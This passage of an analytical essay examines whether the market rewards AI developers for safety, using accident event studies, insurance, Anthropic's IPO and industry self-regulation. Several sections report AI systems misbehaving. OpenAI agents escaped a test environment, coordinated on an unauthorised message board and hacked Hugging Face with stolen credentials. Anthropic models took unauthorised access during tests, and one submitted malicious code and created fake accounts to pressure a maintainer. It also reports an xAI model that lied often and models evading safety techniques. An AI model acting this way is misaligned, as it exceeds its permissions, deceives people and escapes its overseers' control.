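Anthropic's caution may have made the order more likely. For two months the company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, so a report that someone had beaten the safeguards on Fable, which shares its underlying model, would alarm officials. Thompson thought it understandable for cynics to ask why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing "exactly what you claim to want". A developer that had released a similar model without warning might have attracted less attention, but it would also have missed the months of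 private testing in which to fix the problems.

### Caution, lobbying or politics

Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude explain the lost contract well. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose and Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon bought from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But the limits don't easily explain the much harsher steps that followed, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years while praising the product.

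The government told the court that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Its behaviour makes that hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks that "we are very close here", which officials who feared sabotage would have had no reason to write.

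Politics explains the tone and timing better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin thought the government might have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. Anthropic warned investors about political backlash in its October share prospectus.

Anthropic's lobbying is a weaker explanation. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked the company for supporting AI regulation, for not supporting Trump, and for its limits on military use. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim about regulation. The timing also makes the lobbying explanation less likely, since Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025 and the Pentagon still awarded Anthropic its agreement the next month.

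Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI could help explain why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but the conclusion depends on whether OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon contained similar limits, as Altman said. If it did, the government punished one company and hired another that was just as cautious, which suggests a political motive. In the leaked memo, however, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had conceded more, and the difference in treatment has an ordinary commercial explanation. Each executive's account therefore supports the other side's explanation of the blacklisting.

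### The charge of regulatory capture

The administration began complaining about Anthropic's lobbying before the Pentagon dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was bending regulation to its own benefit. He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic depends on start-ups as customers.

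The exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups, but SB 53 could still burden Anthropic's larger competitors. If Epoch AI's count is right, Anthropic backed a law whose heaviest duties applied to xAI and OpenAI but not yet to Anthropic. However, a developer planning bigger models would expect those duties to apply to it soon, and Anthropic has already written its compliance framework.

Salop and Scheffman's theory suggests that Anthropic gained little from any burden SB 53 put on its competitors, because a rule helps the leading firm only if it makes each extra unit more expensive for competitors to produce. SB 53 mainly requires companies to write and publish documents. That costs the same whether OpenAI serves a million users or a billion, so the law gives OpenAI no reason to raise its prices. Even if xAI had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, Anthropic's customers would still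 pay the same for Claude.

Export controls fit the charge much better. Anthropic supports them, and they limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, which makes each extra unit of computing more expensive for those competitors. But in Denicolò's model the efficient firm profits from the law whether or not it helps society, so Anthropic's interest in export controls doesn't show whether they are good policy.

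Anthropic has also acted like a firm that wants to head off regulation. The draft federal bill on Calvin's list of complaints could have overridden state rules that the company had supported. A single national law might suit a careful company simply because it would deal with one regulator instead of several.

Denicolò also assumed a government that wants to know whether a stricter rule is affordable. California's legislature acted that way when it turned voluntary frameworks into law. The Trump administration opposed regulation for most of 2026, so evidence that safety rules were cheap did not help Anthropic in Washington. In 2023, the Biden administration had asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. An election can therefore change the political value of a safeguard that may take a developer years to build.

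## Accidents, lawsuits and investors

A safeguard can pay for itself even if no customer, employee or official ever notices it, because it may save the firm the cost of an accident. Like insurance, it costs a known sum every year and protects against a large loss that may never come. Its value to the firm depends on how much of that loss the firm itself would bear. The imaginary developer's classifier saved $130 million a year because a serious accident would have cost the developer $6.5 billion. If an accident cost it only $500 million, the same reduction in risk would be worth $10 million a year, and the developer would lose $140 million a year on the classifier instead of $20 million.

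Nobody has measured that loss for a serious AI accident. Economists have measured it for airlines, carmakers and chemical companies, usually with an event study. They use the rest of the market's movements to predict what a company's share price would have been in the days around an accident if it hadn't happened, and treat the difference from the actual price as investors' estimate of what the accident will cost the company.

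### Airline crashes and car recalls

Insurers cover most of the direct costs of a plane crash, but airlines cannot insure against losing passengers. To test whether this risk gives airlines a reason to be safer, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the United States stopped regulating fares and routes, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Airlines' share prices fell significantly after crashes, but shareholders' losses were very small compared with the harm a crash does to society.

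*Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) reported that the average crash cut an airline's stock market value by $4.5 million. The temporary loss of demand was about 15% of one month's revenue, or around $40 million for an average jet airline. If a crash kills 100 people and society values each life at $2 million, the airline's shareholders bear only about 2% of the harm.

Moses and Savage thought passengers react so little because crashes are rare and seem to strike airlines at random, so people assume all airlines are about equally safe. AI companies' business customers have even less reason to react when an accident hurts only strangers.

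The evidence on car recalls is more disputed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied recalls from 1975 to 1981 and concluded in 1985 that shareholders lost far more than the recalls themselves cost. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the same period in 1988. They excluded overlapping recalls, since either one could have caused a fall in the share price, and the effect nearly vanished. The table's figures come from *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that extended the test to 2016. All three cover the period from five days before the recall to five days after.

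| Study | Recalls | Years | Average effect on share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 1975–1981 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | 29 | 1975–1981 | −0.31% (not significant) |
| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | +0.3% (not significant) |

Stephan counted only recalls of more than 250,000 cars, so small recalls cannot explain the lack of an effect. Investors may have come to expect recalls and allowed for them in the price.

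Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimated that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of companies that make cars and other transport equipment. The estimate relied on the timing of recalls and on Jarrell and Peltzman's result that a company's value falls by twelve times the direct cost of a recall. If Hoffer and colleagues were right, the 8.3% estimate is too high. Even with Jarrell and Peltzman's larger penalty, Jovanovic's model implied that companies put too little effort into avoiding defects, and that a tax on recalls would improve matters.

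### When one firm's accident hurts the others

A company's accident can also cost its competitors money. Jarrell and Peltzman found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on rival carmakers, so Jarrell and Peltzman's car result is as uncertain as the rest of their study.

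The best evidence comes from the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. An average accident, which injured three or four workers, cut the responsible company's share price by about 1.4% and those of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.15%. If a worker died, the responsible company's share price fell another 2.6% and the others' another 0.83%.

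These spillovers depended heavily on public fear. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The chairman of Union Carbide said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989 it lowered them by about 1.1%, almost as much as the responsible company's shares typically fell.

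American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety rules that their trade association made a condition of membership. After it began, the spillovers became negligible. But the programme had no independent inspectors, and earlier research had found that members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Barnett and King thought it worked by reassuring people, through plant tours, advertising and a quick joint response to accidents. They also found that an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member, but that members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies.

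This weakens the reward for being careful alone. Suppose that the imaginary developer has four rivals without the classifier, that each has a 3% chance of an accident every year, and that a rival's accident costs the developer $650 million, a tenth of what its own would. Rivals' accidents then cost the developer an average of $78 million a year, which its classifier cannot prevent. The classifier also saves the four rivals a total of $52 million a year by making an accident at the developer less likely. The developer therefore loses $20 million a year by using the classifier, while the industry as a whole, including the developer, gains $32 million.

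The careful firm may also gain few customers from a rival's accident. If the public blames AI in general, some of the rival's customers will stop using AI instead of switching.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters, is the clearest case so far of an AI company that faced lawsuits over safety and then failed. Families sued it over harm to underage users. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle cases that included the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360. Kentucky sued the company the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described this as the first such case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the app had no effective age checks, no parental controls and too little filtering of violent and sexual content.

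Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that, starting in late November, it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It said that questions from regulators were part of the reason (Fortune, 2025). The ban presumably drove away many users, so both the safeguard and the earlier harm hurt the company.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped leave it unable to generate enough cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) put more weight on the costs. The company was still burning large amounts of cash after making its product worse for users.

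The lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's failure. It might have survived them if it had been profitable, but it might also have failed without them because it was losing money. OpenAI faces similar cases, including one over the death of a 16-year-old, for which it denies responsibility (Fortune, 2026). Those cases have not threatened OpenAI's survival, because it has far more money.

Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, as Futurism noted in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy" (October 2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million. Anyone with a new claim for serious harm would have to share what is left with the other creditors. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the damage it might do. Such a firm has less reason to buy safeguards.

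### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The outside evaluator METR reported in its "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

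California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much broader than the new AI statute, SB 53. A developer that fully complies with SB 53 could still face a suit like this one.

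Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company that advertises its caution and falls short will face more legal risk than one that promised nothing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that the company then refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. Disclosing more than the law demands might have spared OpenAI part of the case.

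OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, the same argument Union Carbide's chairman made after Bhopal. OpenAI also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

OpenAI's business has suffered little visible damage so far. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in the quarter when it disclosed the attack, so any loss of customers was too small to stop its growth, much as with the airlines. But the lawsuit has barely begun, and some of the damage may also have come through OpenAI's stricter release standards, which the company says are slowing it down.

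### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic earns the best safety grades of any developer, but its models have also broken into other people's systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

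A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute went wrong in July 2026 when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute said in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

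These incidents don't show that Anthropic's caution is useless. If good safeguards cut the yearly chance of at least one embarrassing incident from 90% to 60%, a careful company and a careless one would still be more likely than not to both have an incident in the same year. Careful companies also test for dangerous abilities more often, which gives their models more chances to escape from a test, and they are more likely to publish what happened.

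The incidents limit the value of safeguards as insurance. A company that pays for extra safety and has an accident anyway bears both costs, and its reputation for safety may make the accident more newsworthy. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. California has sued only OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI's agents did more harm or because the state thought the company was obstructive.

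### Grok's images

xAI, which came third from last in the Future of Life Institute's index, had a different kind of scandal. In the first days of 2026 people used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI restricted the image tool within weeks.

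The scandal did not visibly deter investors. On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and in early February Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. These deals are weak evidence of how much the scandal cost xAI, since the new investors had probably agreed terms before it broke and Musk controlled both companies in the February purchase. They do show that a company with weak safeguards and a serious public failure could still raise money when demand for AI shares was strong.

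### Whether insurers reward caution

Insurers could give developers a reason to be careful that customers don't give them. They can charge riskier firms more, inspect them, leave them to pay the first part of any loss and refuse to cover those that ignore their standards. But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's pressure outweighs moral hazard.

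The classifier's value to the imaginary developer depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the developer insures $1 billion of its $6.5 billion accident loss. The classifier cuts the chance of an accident by two percentage points, which saves the insurer an average of $20 million a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by that amount, the classifier is worth as much to the developer as it was without insurance. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the developer doesn't receive that $20 million, and a yearly loss of $20 million on the classifier becomes $40 million.

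Evidence from other industries suggests that insurers often charge all firms in an industry much the same. Moses and Savage wrote that airline premiums usually followed the whole industry's safety record rather than each airline's. After Bhopal, one insurance broker complained that underwriters were avoiding anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. Insurers may also find it hard to price the safety of each frontier AI firm. Serious accidents are rare and models change every few months, so insurers have few past claims for estimating how much a particular safeguard helps.

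*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thought insurance could do the most good for such catastrophes, because customers and courts do little to discipline AI firms over them. But Trout did not expect this to happen without help, since insurers competing for business may set premiums too low or help clients satisfy checklists instead of reducing risk.

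Trout proposed that the law require frontier developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since it would help to pay for their accidents. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, which would amount to insuring itself.

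### Do responsible companies make more money?

Investors might reward safety even where customers and insurers do not. *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009), by Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh, combined 251 studies of whether socially responsible companies do better financially. The average correlation between social and financial performance was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Social performance therefore statistically accounted for less than 2% of the variation in financial performance.

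Even that weak link may exist because profits lead to good conduct, rather than the reverse. Margolis and colleagues found that past profits predicted later good conduct at least as well as good conduct predicted later profits. The same doubt applies to any link between AI developers' revenues and their safety grades.

The link was strongest for charitable giving, environmental performance and misdeeds that had become public, and weakest for corporate policies and transparency. Safety frameworks and published risk reports fall into the last two categories. If AI companies resemble other companies, investors will react more to an accident than to documents describing how a company hopes to prevent one.

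### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The section on risks takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. At almost 70,000 words, it is more than four times as long as the same section in Meta's prospectus, by Axios's count. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company may lose track of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research. Its models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, so the company's ability to measure how well they behave "may decline".

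Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is not in itself evidence of candour. The passages on competition are better evidence, since a company trying to look safe would have little reason to include them. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. An investor who believes this will see any safeguard that slows that work as a threat to the value of the shares.

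In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Shareholders will find it hard to force Anthropic to be less careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose most of the directors. The company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. For the same reasons, shareholders could not easily make Anthropic more careful either. Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule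 the trust.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, raising about $81 billion. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). They fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?", Fortune, December 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price (Fortune, "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", December 2026).

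At these prices, the company's value went from $1.75 trillion to less than $1.5 trillion and then to about $2.2 trillion in just over two weeks. Investors may care about safety even if they move the price mainly for other reasons. Suppose a safeguard added $500 million to Anthropic's yearly profit and investors valued each dollar of that profit at $30. The safeguard would add $15 billion to the company's value, or about 1% at its lowest price, which would be too small to detect among swings of this size.

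The listing shows that a company can turn away military work, delay a model and warn of human extinction, and still raise more money than any before it, but not that investors paid extra for the caution. They may have wanted the company's growth and put up with its safeguards, or doubted that it would keep them. Comparing Anthropic with competitors doesn't settle this, because the share prices of Google and Meta depend mostly on advertising.

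A share price also leaves out harm to strangers, unless courts, customers or governments make the company pay for it. It is an even worse guide to the risk of extinction. Investors who expected extinction would gain nothing by selling, since they would not live to spend the money.

Event studies can now measure what investors think of particular decisions, as they have for chemical companies. The appeals court in Washington has yet to say whether it will reconsider the Pentagon's supply chain label on Anthropic. If the court refused and Anthropic's shares fell by 1% more than the market, investors would be putting the cost of that refusal at about $22 billion at early December's price. The full cost of the label would be higher, because the share price already reflects the chance that the company loses.

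## Whether rivals copy a safer firm or undercut it

When one company adds a safeguard that no law requires, its rivals can copy the safeguard or win over the customers who dislike it. Some people expect a race to the top, in which customers, staff and officials favour the safer firm until the others catch up. Others expect a race to the bottom, in which careless firms grow until the careful one gives up its safeguard.

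The same safeguard can lead a rival to copy a safer firm or to undercut it. Suppose the imaginary developer has one rival of the same size, and any customer who leaves one company joins the other. In the original example, the classifier attracted 1% of sales and drove away 2%, and the developer lost $20 million a year. The rival would gain $50 million from the customers who moved. If it installed the classifier too, nobody would have a reason to move, and each company would gain only the $30 million left over from having fewer accidents, so the rival does better without it.

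If a trusted certificate makes the classifier attract 5% of sales, the developer gains $180 million and the rival loses $150 million. If the rival then copies the developer, each gains $30 million. Rivals copy a safeguard when it is profitable, but the copying removes most of the first company's gain.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule by undercutting it, and Anthropic relaxed the rule within weeks. Companies can try to prevent such undercutting by adopting a standard together. Two American industries did so after disasters, with very different results.

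### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The American chemical industry's trade association launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Barnett and King found that the programme calmed investors, but that does not necessarily mean it made the companies cleaner.

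Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

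*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compared members' pollution with that of other companies. King and Lenox used the toxic-emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, which covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

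The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm but more confident that it did not help. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, also found no benefit after accounting for companies choosing whether to join.

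Large and well-known companies, and those that made little besides chemicals, were more likely to join because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. Membership let them tell a court or a journalist that they followed accepted practice. A common code also made companies look alike, so outsiders found it harder to pick out the bad ones.

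*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) called companies that joined the chemical industry's self-regulation programme and did the work "leaders", and those that joined without making the effort "laggards". Free riders, mostly small firms or firms with little chemical business, stayed outside and still benefited from the industry's better reputation. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) examined why leaders kept paying. Ten years of data fitted the idea that members wanted to preserve a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than that membership brought them a private reward. A company with a large enough share of an industry may therefore pay for safety that also benefits its rivals, if it believes the effort would collapse without its support.

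The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, viewed the programme more favourably and credited executives of leading firms with pressing others to follow the codes. The emissions data from the 1990s give that view little support. But by 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

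### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every operator has belonged to it since.

The National Commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site and several more on preparation and reports. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting.

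Good grades also lowered the price of insuring a plant, because operators buy their insurance from a mutual company that they own together, and it charged less for plants with good grades. An operator that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. The mutual resembles the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposed for AI developers. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among the five factors that made INPO work, under the heading of accountability.

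INPO could also count on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns led the regulator to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

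American nuclear reactors became much safer. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and ran at 63% of its capacity. By 2007 most had no such shutdowns and the median plant ran at more than 91%, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Workers' radiation doses had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the regulator was demanding more of operators in the same years. INPO also keeps its findings about individual plants confidential. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some INPO inspections were not sceptical enough and that the industry pays for them.

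| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every operator |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Visiting teams, every two years |
| Cost of doing badly | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Exposure to other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible action by the regulator |
| Competition among members | Strong | Limited by regulation |
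| Effect on safety | No faster improvement than non-members | Large improvement, with no non-members for comparison |

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly argued that effective programmes need impartial checks and an outsider who can discipline members. The National Commission gave two examples of what happens without a regulator. In 2004 American officials let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. The head of the responsible agency declared the scheme a failure and ended it in 2008. Electricity companies wrote a voluntary plan for storing coal ash instead of accepting regulation, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

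INPO also had advantages beyond its design. Regulation limited competition between operators, so most could not win one another's customers by spending less on safety. Safety also saved operators money directly, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown cost roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

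New companies are less sure that they need INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a framework built around large reactors. Most of the newcomers have never run a plant, so they have not seen the savings that safety brought the older companies.

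Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, and an accident at one could damage them all. But they compete for the same customers. No American regulator can shut down an AI model on the evidence of an industry inspector, and no insurer sets premiums by comparing developers' safety grades. In those respects AI is closer to the chemical industry of the 1990s.

### How safety frameworks spread

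Safety frameworks are the best example of copying in AI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and wanted other companies to adopt similar rules, writing that they should be "exportable". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month the major American developers promised at a summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds and act when their models crossed them. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers.

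Imitation explains the early part of this well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and both have the same structure as Anthropic's, in which levels of danger trigger particular safeguards. However, both companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, so they knew governments were watching.

Government pressure explains the later adoption of safety frameworks better than customer demand does. xAI signed the Seoul pledge, published a draft full of placeholders in February 2025, and missed its own deadline before publishing a more complete version that August. If it had expected customers to reward a framework, it would have had reason to finish sooner.

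A framework is also cheap to publish. If ten people worked on one for a year at $1 million each, it would cost $10 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of what delaying Mythos cost Anthropic. The larger cost comes later, when a model crosses a threshold and the company has to add safeguards or delay its release. In 2023 that was a distant possibility, but by early 2026 it was happening.

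In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher described what some developers did at that point. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and is critical of the industry.

- **xAI** had promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that limit it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%.
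- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods.
- **Google** released an improved version of its Deep Think system in the same month and pointed to safety tests of an earlier model. It later said that it had done additional tests.

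Two outside critics disputed OpenAI's reading, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale. The companies had copied the written framework more closely than the practice, much as polluting chemical companies adopted the codes of Responsible Care. When every developer has a framework, buyers find it harder to tell which developers follow their own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

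In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it set itself three more conditions:

- lowering the requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
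- OpenAI must announce the change
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The argument is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that can help make a weapon, a strict filter on OpenAI's model annoys honest customers and stops few attackers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a response to shifts in the industry.

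The condition about staying ahead of the rival is weak. If OpenAI's filter blocked 90% of attacks and the rival's blocked 30%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to block only 31% and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk is the main protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. A second poorly protected model can add risk even when one already exists, because the second may be more capable or a government may shut down the first. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the section.

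Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy. The table draws on GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches a danger threshold | Stop training unless Anthropic can be certain the model will be safe | Developers should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely |
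| Who has to do it | Anthropic, whatever its rivals do | Nobody. Anthropic recommends it to the industry and will "strive to advance" it |
| What Anthropic promises to do alone | Some of what it now recommends to everyone | A separate list of safeguards |

The new policy also includes a safety roadmap, public risk reports and rules for outside review of them. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, so both companies now have written rules about how rivals' conduct affects their own. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in its first 29 months and five between late February and early July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision can strengthen a policy, but it makes any single version less useful as a promise.

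### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If Anthropic alone stopped, it would lose customers and influence, and the world would be hardly any safer. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

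Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a less obvious reason. The old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would cost the company $1 billion in delayed sales, for example, that much money could depend on how its own employees interpreted an ambiguous test result. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise that a company enforces on itself can make the company less honest in its safety testing. An outside tester could remove some of that pressure without weakening the promise, although the company would still have to accept the result.

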